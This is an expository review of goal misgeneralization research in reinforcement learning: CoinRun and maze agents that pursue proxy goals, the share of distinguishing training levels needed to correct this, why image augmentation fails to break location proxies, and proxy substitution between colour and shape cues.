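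In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) reached a more negative conclusion. They studied whether a CoinRun agent could avoid goal misgeneralization by asking a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, and their analysis suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. If so, the agent could not notice that the coin had moved, and its own sense of unfamiliarity would be a poor guide to when to ask. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that agents trained without randomly placed coins missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, but the coin's effect may have been too small or too dependent on the coin's surroundings for the analysis to detect.

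The maze agent's network, by contrast, does respond to the cheese. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* traces the route the agent is following in some of the network's channels, which are grids of numbers computed from the image. When the cheese was in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, these channels pointed along the path to it. When the cheese was farther away, they often pointed to the corner instead. This fits the idea that training with cheese near the corner taught the agent a skill tied to that part of the maze. Training with cheese elsewhere would then have to extend an existing skill, whereas a CoinRun agent that does not represent the coin would first have to learn to detect it.

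## How many levels must separate the goal from its proxy

Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out when an agent can pursue a proxy goal and still count as well trained. In three maze games, they then varied the share of levels that separate the goal from its proxy, and found that agents needed between about 1% and about 10% to learn the intended goal.

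### Which levels count as distinguishing

They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal on that level is also optimal there for the intended goal. When the cheese is in the corner, for example, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so training on that level never penalizes a mouse for heading to the corner.

A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less than the best possible return under the intended goal. To specify how much less, the definition uses a constant C. With R as the intended reward function and R̃ as the proxy's, a level θ is C-distinguishing if

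$$\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)>C\quad\text{for some }\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V^{\tilde R}(\pi';\theta)$$

The words "at least one" matter in unusual cases, such as a level where walls cut the mouse off from the corner. Every policy then scores zero under the proxy goal, so every policy is optimal for it, including one that ignores the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, even though the mouse might well find the cheese. This is why the paper's full term is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing".

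Moving the cheese does not always produce a distinguishing level. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, no policy can get any reward and the agent learns nothing from the level. This happened in about 7% of the mazes in which the researchers placed the cheese at random. They still counted these mazes when they set the share of distinguishing levels, so the useful share was slightly lower than the stated one.

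The distinguishing share, α, is the fraction of training levels where the goal and its proxy conflict, and β is the same fraction among the levels where the agent is eventually used. The worrying case is when they almost never conflict in training but almost always do afterwards (α close to 0 and β close to 1).

### What the proxy costs during training

Theorem 1 in the paper concerns ordinary training, which tries to maximize average return over a fixed distribution of levels. The argument is short. First, rescale the rewards so that the return in any level lies between 0 and 1. (In CoinRun, this means counting a coin as 1 instead of 10.) Then compare the best possible policy, π\*, with a policy π̃ that pursues the proxy goal everywhere:

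1. In non-distinguishing levels, π̃ loses nothing, because whatever is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal.
2. In a distinguishing level, π̃ loses at most 1, because the best possible return is at most 1 and the worst is 0. Call its average loss in these levels L.
3. Distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of training, so the average loss over all of training is

$$V^R(\pi^*;\Lambda)-V^R(\tilde\pi;\Lambda)=(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha L\le\alpha$$

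4. Real training rarely finds the best policy. Suppose it ends with some policy whose average return is within ε of the best, where ε is the optimization error. If α ≤ ε, the proxy-pursuing policy is close enough to the best to be that policy.

By the theorem, such a policy can be optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and still lose more than βC there under the intended goal. If every deployment level is distinguishing and C is 0.9, the agent can lose more than 90% of the possible return, even though it lost no more than α in training.

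When α is zero, the agent incurs no penalty for pursuing the proxy, however long it trains on the same levels. When α is above zero, the exact condition is αL ≤ ε, which is easier to meet than α ≤ ε if the agent often achieves the intended goal by accident.

The same arithmetic limits the damage once α exceeds ε. If a policy is within ε of the best over all of training, its losses in distinguishing levels, multiplied by α, cannot exceed ε. Its average loss in those levels is therefore at most

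$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

With an optimization error of 1%, this limit is 100% when α is 1%, 50% when α is 2%, and 10% when α is 10%. The guarantee improves gradually as α rises, and an agent may pursue the cheese in most places while still ignoring it in a few. The limit also applies only to levels drawn in the same way as the distinguishing levels in training, so it doesn't cover kinds of distinguishing levels that training left out.

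### The cost of ignoring the coin

In CoinRun, if L is the 41% miss rate of the agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested, and 2% of levels have randomly placed coins, an agent that ignores the coin loses about 0.8% of the possible return. The theorem's cruder limit is 2%, because it allows for an agent that loses everything in distinguishing levels.

A loss of 0.8% is smaller than the error rate of a well-trained CoinRun agent. In the experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, the deeper network still failed 1.7% of levels after training on an unlimited supply. The choice of goal did not cause those failures, because the coin was always at the end of the level. If the agents in the 2% experiment had a similar error rate, an agent that ignored the coin would have counted as good enough under Theorem 1. In practice, training still moved the agents most of the way towards pursuing the coin.

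This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows only that the policies that are good enough include a bad one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they are describing a possibility, not modelling which policies training favours. Training keeps adjusting the policy wherever one action earns more than another, so it doesn't pick at random from everything within ε of the best. In a level with the coin on a high platform, an agent that jumps up earns 1 and an agent that runs on earns 0. That difference is large within the level, even though it barely affects the average.

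Theorem 1 is therefore most useful as a warning that a high average return doesn't rule out a proxy goal. An agent whose average return is within 1% of the best could still be pursuing a proxy goal that lowers its return by 0.8%. But a designer can't use the theorem to choose α, because the right choice depends on how training behaves.

### Thresholds in three maze games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three games played on a 13 × 13 grid, with episodes of at most 128 steps. Each square had a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent received the maze as a stack of grids of zeros and ones, called channels, rather than as an image. Separate channels marked the walls, the mouse, the cheese and so on.

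- **Cheese in the Corner:** The cheese is in the top-left corner in ordinary levels and in a random place in distinguishing ones.
- **Cheese on a Dish:** The maze also contains a dish. In ordinary levels the cheese and the dish share a random square, and in distinguishing levels each has its own. Only the cheese earns reward, but reaching either one ends the episode. Six channels mark the dish and one marks the cheese, which makes the dish easier to learn.
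- **Keys and Chests:** The mouse earns reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is nearly always sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

Keys and Chests fits the definitions only approximately. Even with few keys, a mouse that collects them all first may open its first chest a little later than it should, so the ordinary levels contain slight evidence against the proxy.

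The researchers trained agents by domain randomization. They varied α, the share of distinguishing levels, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also trained agents with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. Training lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. A run of 200 million steps used about 1.6 million levels, so the smallest nonzero α gave about 16 distinguishing levels in the entire run, and an α of 0.1 gave about 156,000.

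They then measured each agent's average return on 256 distinguishing levels. Domain randomization needed an α of around 10% in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, but only around 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below these values, the agents' scores under the proxy goal showed that they had the wrong goal, not just poor skills.

The paper gives these thresholds only to the nearest power of ten. The change can be partial. For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested one trained agent from each setting in 122 copies of a single maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained with a larger α generally reached the cheese in more positions, but some failed at particular positions. The ε/α limit allows this kind of partial failure.

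They also restricted the cheese in the distinguishing levels to a region near the corner and varied the region's size. This could have shown whether a few distant placements help training more than a few nearby ones, which the earlier CoinRun and Maze experiments did not settle. But domain randomization did poorly for every region size, so the results do not show how much distance matters.

### Why 2% did so much in CoinRun

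CoinRun seems to have needed a smaller share of distinguishing levels than two of the three maze games. Some of the difference comes from how the researchers judged success. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a 2% share as preventing goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, but Langosco and colleagues reported a great improvement at 2% and further gains at larger shares. The maze thresholds use a stricter standard, marking the share below which returns on distinguishing levels begin to fall. CoinRun's threshold might be well above 2% by that standard.

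The games also differ in several ways that could affect the threshold:

| Game | Training steps | Rough loss from ignoring the goal in a distinguishing level | Distinguishing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 200 million | 0.4 | 2% greatly reduced the problem |
| Cheese in the Corner | 200 million | 0.9 | About 10% needed |
| Cheese on a Dish | 200 million | 0.9 | About 1% needed |
| Keys and Chests | 400 million | Small, unless time runs out | About 10% needed |

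Longer training should reduce the optimization error, and therefore the share of levels that must separate the goal from its proxy. But CoinRun and both cheese games used the same number of steps, and Keys and Chests used twice as many without needing a smaller share. The same number of steps may still have produced different amounts of learning, since the CoinRun agents' learning rate was ten times higher and each update could change the network more.

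Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this more directly in Cheese on a Dish by extending training to 1.5 billion steps. With an α of 0.1%, agents gradually switched from the dish to the cheese. With smaller shares, the extra training brought diminishing returns. One reading is that the total number of training steps in distinguishing levels matters. A share of 1% provides about 2 million such steps over a normal run. Over the extended run, a share of 0.1% provides 1.5 million, but a share of 0.01% provides only 150,000.

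No single amount of experience accounts for the results in all the games. CoinRun agents spent about 4 million steps in episodes with random coins, assuming those episodes were about as long as the others. Agents in Cheese in the Corner needed about 20 million steps in levels that separate the goal from its proxy. Training length therefore helps explain the thresholds within one game but not the difference between CoinRun and Cheese in the Corner.

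An agent should correct a mistake sooner when the loss from it is larger. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse starts on average about 12 steps from the corner, and the maze has about 127 open squares. A mouse that ignores the cheese will run into it on the way to the corner roughly one time in ten, so its loss is about 0.9, more than twice the loss in CoinRun. This rough estimate ignores detours around walls and any cheese the mouse finds while wandering near the corner afterwards.

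On this reasoning, Cheese in the Corner should have needed fewer distinguishing levels than CoinRun. Ignoring the cheese reduces return by about 0.9% when α is 1%, while ignoring the coin reduces it by 0.8% when α is 2%. Yet agents trained on Cheese in the Corner with an α of 1% still went to the corner. The two cheese games also have similar losses in return, but their thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

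The size of the loss is a better explanation for Keys and Chests. A mouse that collects too many keys can still open the chests later. The game discounts reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a detour of 30 steps reduces the value of a chest by only about 3%. The mistake causes a large loss only if the episode ends with chests unopened. Small losses may be one reason this game needed 10% even with twice as much training.

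**Visibility of the goal.** An agent may take longer to learn a goal that is hard to see. This can't be why the corner game needed more levels than CoinRun, because its cheese has a channel to itself, while CoinRun's coin is a few pixels in a busy image. The visibility of the proxy has a clearer effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the number of channels that marked the dish and kept the rest of the game the same. With one channel, domain randomization was fairly robust even at small values of α. Extra channels made agents much more likely to go for the dish.

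This comparison is the cleanest because the penalty for choosing the dish stayed the same throughout. Even with exact values of α and L, a designer could not predict whether the agent would learn the intended goal. The 1% threshold in Cheese on a Dish is partly a result of the researchers' choice of six channels.

### Which policies training finds first

The difference between the two cheese games may come from how much an agent has to change to give up the proxy. In Cheese on a Dish, the dish moves from level to level, so an agent that pursues it has already learned to find an object and navigate to it. To pursue the cheese, it only needs to respond to a different object. In the other game, a mouse that goes to the corner can ignore objects and keep moving up and left around the walls. To pursue the cheese, it has to learn to navigate to any square in the maze.

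In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account that fits this idea. They study an idealized form of learning that trades off a policy's regret, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible, against its complexity. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ. Roughly, a policy is simple if many different settings of the network's weights produce about the same return, and complex if the weights must be set more precisely.

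After the agent has learned from n episodes, the idealized learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

$$nG+\lambda\log n$$

where G is the policy's regret. The first term grows faster than the second. Early on, a simple policy with high regret can win, but a more complex policy with lower regret eventually overtakes it. If the simple policy pursues the proxy and the complex one pursues the intended goal, the difference in regret is about αL. The switch then comes at a number of episodes n\* that satisfies

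$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*}=\frac{\lambda_{\text{goal}}-\lambda_{\text{proxy}}}{\alpha L}$$

Reducing α to a tenth therefore delays the switch by slightly more than a factor of ten. Making the intended goal more complex relative to the proxy also delays it. On this account, the α required depends on how long training lasts, and any value above zero is eventually sufficient, though that may take far longer than any practical training run.

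Elliott and colleagues tested the predicted order of learning in a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner, with an 11 × 11 grid and no inner walls. This version has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate each policy's regret exactly. In one run, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes. In the others, it was equally likely to be on any square. The agent first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Then it moved steadily towards the top-left region, passing through the cheese when it could. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated complexity rose.

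The agent first learned to head for the corner, even though the cheese was placed at random in about two thirds of its episodes. Those episodes did reward it for later switching from the corner to the cheese. If training had ended early, the agent would have had a proxy goal despite a very large α.

Applying this account to the thresholds is conjecture, because nobody has compared the complexity of the two policies in CoinRun or Cheese on a Dish. In CoinRun, the gap in complexity may be small if the agent only needs to learn short detours, but large if it must first learn to detect the coin. Elliott and colleagues also acknowledge that exactly how their idealized learner relates to real training is an open problem.

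Brown and Young take a more empirical approach and aim to predict the agent's goal from the details of training. A designer would need reliable predictions like these to work out α in advance for a new game. Until those are available, the practical option is to train agents with several values of α and test them on distinguishing levels, as in the maze experiments.

Another option is to make better use of the distinguishing levels already in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose replaying the levels in which the agent has the highest estimated regret. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of this method worked with an α of 1%, while domain randomization failed. In Keys and Chests, however, one version did worse than domain randomization, apparently because it estimated the best possible return from the highest score achieved so far, and agents seldom scored well by chance in levels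 with few chests.

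## Changing what the agent sees versus changing where the goal is

The coin and cheese experiments changed where the reward was, which requires control over the level generator. Designers often do something easier and alter only the images that reach the agent, for example by shifting them or changing their colours. This can help an agent cope with unfamiliar graphics. It can also break a proxy goal that depends on colour or texture, but not one that depends on location, because the coin is still at the end of every level.

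### State, rendering and reward

A game has a hidden state s, which records where everything is, including the character, the walls and the coin. A rendering map φ turns that state into the image o = φ(s) that the agent sees. The reward depends on the state, not the image. In CoinRun, the character earns 10 when it touches the coin, whatever their colours.

In *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use this picture to distinguish two ways of changing appearance. A designer can edit the finished image or change the rendering map, which usually requires access to the simulator. Both count as observation augmentation because neither changes the underlying state, whereas structural randomization does.

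| Change | What it alters | Examples | Levels with the coin at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation after rendering | The finished image | Crops, colour shifts, noise | Still 100% |
| Augmentation in rendering | The map from state to image | Textures, lighting, camera angle | Still 100% |
| Structural randomization | The state | Position of the coin | Fewer than 100% |

The last column follows from the definitions. Suppose the designer applies a random transformation T to every image and chooses T without regard to the state. Then

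$$P(\text{coin at the end}\mid T)=P(\text{coin at the end})=1$$

Giving each of 100,000 CoinRun levels a thousand colour schemes would produce 100 million different-looking levels, but the distinguishing share α would still be zero.

Augmentation could still influence whether the agent learns to pursue the coin or the end of the level, by making one of them easier to learn. Random colours make a coin harder to recognize, but the agent can learn to keep moving right without using colour. Augmentation might therefore make the agent more likely to pursue the end of the level instead of the coin, though this is conjecture.

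Mirroring the agent's images can, in effect, also move the goal, depending on the controls. Suppose the cheese is always in the top-right corner of the maze, and the designer mirrors half of the images. If the controls stay the same, pressing "right" moves the mouse left on a mirrored screen, and going up and right in the underlying maze still always leads to the cheese. If the designer also swaps the left and right controls, the agent is in effect playing a mirrored maze with cheese in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always heads for the top right fails half the time. This amounts to structural randomization, even though the designer changed only the images and controls. In CoinRun, the same changes would reverse the direction of travel but leave the coin at the end.

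### Overfitting to the scoreboard

Augmentation addresses a problem that *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated with the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The agent trained on 47 levels and earned reward for moving forward. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard. Because the game is deterministic, the timer is a good guide to how far the character has come. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the 5,000 points at which the researchers stopped training.

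Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised scores on 11 unseen levels by about 10%, from 1,052 to 1,141 for a simple network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a deeper one. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gain is probably real, though modest. The saliency maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which move backwards as the character advances.

Song and colleagues model this by splitting the rendering map into two parts:

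$$\phi_\theta(s)=h\big(f(s),\,g_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here f produces features that look the same in every level, g produces features that differ from one level θ to the next, and h combines them into an image. A policy that ignores g earns the same return however g changes. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which builds on this framework, describes the g features as purely decorative.

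A simple control problem shows why agents use the decoration anyway. The policy is just a matrix. It receives 100 numbers that encode the state in the same way in every level, and 1,000 numbers that encode it differently in each. If K_f is the ideal policy using only the first set and K_g is one that does equally well in a particular level using only the second, then every blend of the two is also perfect in that level:

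$$K_w=\big[\,w\,K_f,\;(1-w)\,K_g\,\big]$$

Only w = 1 works in all levels, but training on a single level does not favor it. Song and colleagues prove, for a one-step version of the problem, that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does not remove the level-specific part. In their experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. Adding layers to the policy narrowed the gap, even though the extra layers did not let the policy represent anything new.

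The framework classifies features by whether they vary between levels, not by whether the designer cares about them. CoinRun's end wall is in every level so, like the coin, it belongs with f. An agent that runs right ignores g completely, so it has no observational overfitting.

The Sonic agent's reliance on the clock is therefore a different failure from running past a coin. The agent was rewarded for moving forward and pursued that goal, but it timed its actions by a cue that was little use in a new level. Covering the clock improved its skill, but hiding CoinRun's end wall would probably do less to correct an agent's goal, because the agent can keep going right without seeing the wall.

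### Crops, colours and random layers

The simplest augmentations shift or crop the image by a few pixels. Mozifian and colleagues describe one well-known method, DrQ, as training the critic to give similar values to slightly shifted copies of the same image. With another, RAD, simple algorithms trained on augmented images matched or beat much more elaborate ones on control tasks. Shifts like these teach the agent that an object's exact pixel position doesn't matter. But the walls, the coin and the character all shift together, so the coin's place in the level stays the same.

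Other methods alter colours. Colour jitter randomly changes brightness, contrast and saturation. Inversion has a 50% chance of turning the image into a negative, greyscale averages the colour channels, and cutout pastes randomly coloured rectangles over the image.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, proposed a more drastic version. They put an extra convolutional layer, a bank of small image filters, in front of the agent's network and gave it new random weights at every training iteration. The layer scrambles colours and fine textures but mostly preserves the layout of the scene. One time in ten, the agent sees the original image, since training only on scrambled ones can be too hard. A second training term encourages the network to form the same internal features for the clean and scrambled versions of an image. At test time, the agent averages its decisions over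 ten random layers. Placing the random layer deeper in the network worked less well, which suggests the benefit comes from disturbing low-level detail.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on two small problems. They trained an image classifier to tell dogs from cats using only bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. They also trained an agent on a single CoinRun level with one background, then tested it on the same layout with other backgrounds.

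| Method | Dogs and cats, reversed brightness (% correct) | CoinRun, new backgrounds (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 40.3 | 34.6 |
| Greyscale | 70.9 | 26.9 |
| Cutout | 41.2 | 41.9 |
| Inversion | 47.1 | 37.5 |
| Colour jitter | 43.5 | 43.1 |
| Random layer | 84.4 | 78.1 |

The first column is the closest example here of breaking a proxy. The ordinary classifier was right less than half the time, so it was often classifying by brightness or colour instead of by animal. The random layer made that cue unreliable, and accuracy more than doubled. It is a little odd that greyscale also worked, since a grey photograph of a bright dog is still bright. Presumably the classifier had also been using hue.

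A larger test trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels with half of the game's themes, then tested them on 1,000 levels with the other half. Agents with the random layer succeeded 58.7% of the time, compared with 39.8% for agents trained with cutout. In a 3D maze game, an agent with the random layer scored 358 after training on one set of wall and floor textures, while an ordinary agent trained on 16 sets scored 218. On a simulated robot task, the agent with the random layer scored 357 after training on one scene, and the ordinary agent scored 169 after training on 25, although the ordinary agent's score varied enormously across its three runs.

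These 2019 results come from small networks, so they don't indicate how well the best current methods work. The underlying weakness was still present in 2026, when Cherepanov and colleagues found that image filters kept the agents they tested from finishing most of their levels.

The three tasks also differ in whether the goal's location varied. In the 3D maze, the goal object moved to a random place each time the agent collected it, and in the robot task, the block to be lifted was at a random spot on a table. Those two tasks therefore already included structural randomization. In CoinRun, the coin was at the far right in both training and testing, so the 58.7% could come from agents that pursued the coin, agents that pursued the end of the level, or a mixture.

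Heat maps don't show whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end wall. Lee and colleagues found that their agents attended to "essential objects, such as obstacles and coins", but if the coin is always beside the end wall, an agent can attend to the coin even if it wouldn't follow the coin elsewhere.

### Varied scenery in CoinRun

CoinRun provides a natural experiment because its scenery changes from level to level while the coin stays at the end. According to OpenAI's instructions for Procgen, games use designed backgrounds by default and are not restricted to a single theme. Langosco and colleagues list the settings for their agents and mention no change to the graphics, so the agents very probably trained on 100,000 levels with varied scenery, yet they still ran past the coin.

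Another team's published agent also ran past the coin. It had trained on the original CoinRun, which picks each level's appearance at random from 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 characters and 9 moving obstacles, giving 9,180 possible combinations. Changing the coin's position in 2% of levels did far more to make agents pursue the coin than all this variety in appearance.

Neither case includes a comparison agent trained against plain black backgrounds, so we can't tell how, if at all, the varied scenery affected the preference for the right-hand end. The experiments do show that a large amount of visual variety is not enough to remove a location proxy.

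### When colour is the cue and when it is the goal

Augmentation should work much better against a proxy that exists in the image. One example is the maze agent that trained on yellow lines and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. If the designer wanted lines, giving the line a random colour in each training maze would have made yellow useless as a cue and left shape as the reliable one, without moving any walls or objects.

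If the designer wanted yellow things, the same recolouring would have destroyed the goal. The original mazes are consistent with both goals, so the designer has to decide which features belong to the goal before choosing an augmentation.

Mozifian and colleagues warn that when a robot has to reach a red target, changing the target's colour makes the observations inconsistent with the reward. That seems too strict when only one target is in view, since the robot can still find it by shape. The problem is serious when only colour distinguishes the target from something else. Lee and colleagues accept that their method would fail if good and bad objects had the same shape and differed only in colour, because its random layer might make the good object green in one iteration and purple in the next.

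Tasks that depend on matching colours are safer. If a red key opens a red door, a random layer changes both in the same way, and the agent can still see that they match.

Lee and colleagues tested a harder case, a version of CoinRun with gold coins to collect and silver coins to avoid. Their agent did well, including on new backgrounds. They attribute this to the agent being able to tell the coins apart using other information, such as location. The layout never changed, so the gold coins were always in the same place.

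They present this as evidence that the method is widely applicable, but for proxy goals it is closer to a warning. Randomizing colour made the intended feature unreliable, so the agent may have learned where the gold coin was instead of what it looked like. Swapping the two coins would have shown whether it had, but the test levels changed only the background.

### Choosing what to vary for a robot arm

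Mozifian and colleagues try to give general rules for choosing such changes. They call a change valid if it improves generalization, and argue that any change that leaves the task equivalent is valid. Two situations are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to equivalent situations. Changing the colour of the table, for example, meets this condition.

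The criterion is a good guide to which changes are safe, but a less convincing guarantee that they will help. Repainting every CoinRun level, for example, would meet the criterion without affecting the location proxy.

Another of their results requires more: the designer must be able to intervene on every state variable. The designer can then identify which variables directly determine the reward, assuming linear relationships with Gaussian noise. Real robot tasks rarely satisfy that assumption, but intervening on every variable would include moving the goal, which changes in rendering never do.

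They also argue that the variation need not be realistic. A texture that no real table has is still useful if the agent learns from it that table textures vary. In their simulations, they changed the background colour and the table's colour and texture, but kept the arm and the target the same. They combined this with random crops and shifts, and with a training objective that gives similar internal representations to situations with similar rewards and consequences. Without that objective, the policies overfitted to the training scenes.

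They then ran the best policy from each method ten times on a real arm. The arm touched the target 8 times with their main method, 7 times with a variant, and 5 times with DrQ and the same varied scenes. Ten trials per method are too few to conclude much from the difference between 8 and 5.

The arm started each episode in a random position, but the task had a single goal. If that means the target stayed in one place, the policy could have learned to reach for a fixed point in space. It received the arm's joint positions as well as the images, so it might hardly have needed to look at the target. Varying the target's position would have ruled this out but made the task harder. Mozifian and colleagues found that learning from images with multiple goals was too difficult for their agents in simulated manipulation tasks.

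## When removing one misleading cue leaves another

Randomizing one misleading cue can leave an agent relying on another, either one it switches to or one it was already using. This is called proxy substitution. Suppose a mouse is trained in a maze where the cheese is always yellow and always in the corner, but the designer wants it to find cheese of any colour. If the designer moves the yellow cheese around the maze, a mouse that heads for the corner earns less reward, but a mouse that heads for anything yellow still earns full reward.

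Each proxy goal has its own distinguishing share. Putting the cheese on a random square in every maze raises the share to nearly 100% for the corner proxy but leaves it at zero for the yellow proxy. A position cue can also remain after a colour cue is removed. In Lee and colleagues' game with gold and silver coins, randomizing the colours left the gold coins' fixed positions as a guide.

### A yellow line in a random place

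Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in each maze, so it could not rely on location. Colour and shape both still predicted reward. The agent then chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of test runs (n = 102), excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, randomizing the location had left a colour proxy intact. The experiment doesn't show that randomization made the agent rely more on colour, because the study had no comparison agent trained with the line in a fixed place.

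Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, followed this up with more than 1,000 agents. They first noticed that shrinking the maze image for the agent in the original test made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. To fix this, they built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects redrawn in pure colours so that they stayed visible. Most of their first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference.

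Many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem when the line was green instead of red. This seems to be because of how computers store colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using the red grid alone or the green grid alone, and either method works in every training maze. On a black background, an agent that uses the red grid can see a yellow gem but not a green line. An agent that uses the green grid can see both, so it can tell them apart only by shape.

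Chance largely determined which grid an agent used. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on black backgrounds, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between those two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose a yellow gem over a red line, so the choice of grid explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour over shape.

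This makes substitution easy to miss. Red, yellow, purple and white all have the same full value in the red grid, so if a designer randomized the line's colour among these four, an agent that looks only at that grid would see no variation in the line. The designer might still conclude that colour no longer predicts reward.

Randomizing something irrelevant can also affect which cue the agent picks up. Agents treated red and green lines quite differently when the game used its usual variety of background textures, but the results for the two colours were much more alike when the backgrounds were plain black. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the textures are unevenly spread across the three grids, which would make the line easier to find in some grids than in others.

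A single training run may also be a poor guide to which cue remains. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, exactly one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### Which features win

Brown and Young also placed their goal objects at random, so their agents could choose only by colour and shape. Their 108 agents trained with only the goal object in the maze, and 96 of them had a second stage of training on a red or black object. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which featured one colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on.

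Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects. Black was the weakest feature, probably because the maze walls were also black. Agents trained on black objects chose by shape.

Brown and Young fitted a model to these choices. Each feature has a value, and an agent tends to choose the object whose features have the higher total. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their total reaches a fixed target T, and stronger features take a larger share of the increase. Leaving out interactions between features, a feature of strength k_i gains

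$$\Delta v_i=\frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}\,(T-v)$$

where v is the object's total value before training and the sum covers all of the object's features. The fitted strengths were about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. If all values start at zero, the cross shape gets about two thirds of a red cross's value, but the diamond shape gets only 44% of a red diamond's. The agent never needed to settle which feature was the goal, because either would have earned the reward.

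The formula suggests one way that reliance could shift from one feature to another. If location is one of the goal's features and the designer randomizes it, the other features have to make up the whole target, so their values rise. The strongest of them gains most, whether or not it is the one the designer wanted. This is an extrapolation from Brown and Young's model, because they never trained agents with the goal in a fixed place.

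The same target explains why early training matters. An agent that had learned to seek blue diamonds and then trained on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. Early training also interfered with later learning when the two objects shared a feature. An agent that moved from another red object to red crosses valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on red crosses. Red already accounted for part of the target, so less was left for the new shape to account for.

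Swapping the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences, although mostly when the objects shared a feature. The effect was fairly small overall. A version of the model that ignored the order of training fitted almost as well as the full model, while one that ignored the first stage fitted much worse.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and used one kind of network and one algorithm. The many combinations of objects they tested partly make up for this. But in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, the seed greatly changed individual agents' preferences, so the general patterns in Brown and Young's results are more reliable than any one agent's behaviour.

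### Randomizing late in training

These results suggest that randomization should start early, though neither team tested this. An agent might train first with a yellow line in the corner and then with the line anywhere in the maze. Yellow predicts reward in both stages. If the pattern in Brown and Young's mazes holds, the second stage will strengthen the agent's preference for yellow and give it little reason to learn the shape.

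The training scores might not reveal the problem. Reward often dropped when Brown and Young changed the goal object, then quickly recovered. In some runs it didn't drop at all, because the new object had a feature that the agent already pursued. A designer who randomized the line's position and saw scores hold steady could think the agent had been pursuing the line all along.

But an early preference can still change. Nothing penalized the old preference in the agents' second stage, since the mazes contained only the new object. By contrast, a mouse that heads for an empty corner loses reward, and agents trained on Elliott and colleagues' open grid did switch from the corner to the cheese. Their training included randomly placed cheese from the beginning, though, so their switch doesn't show how well random placement works when added late.

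A distractor, meaning an object that earns no reward, can penalize a preference for colour in the same way. Brown and Young trained more agents with distractors. If a maze contains a red cross as the goal and a red diamond as the distractor, then according to their model, again leaving out interactions, each training step should increase the value of red in proportion to the chance that the agent reaches neither object. That chance shrinks as the agent becomes competent, so red should soon stop gaining value. The cross shape should keep gaining value as long as the agent sometimes goes to the diamond.

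### Several shortcuts at once

Most of the evidence on randomizing one cue among several comes from supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples instead of rewards. Researchers in that field say a model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that models tend to learn a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the relevant features, but also when the relevant features are noisier.

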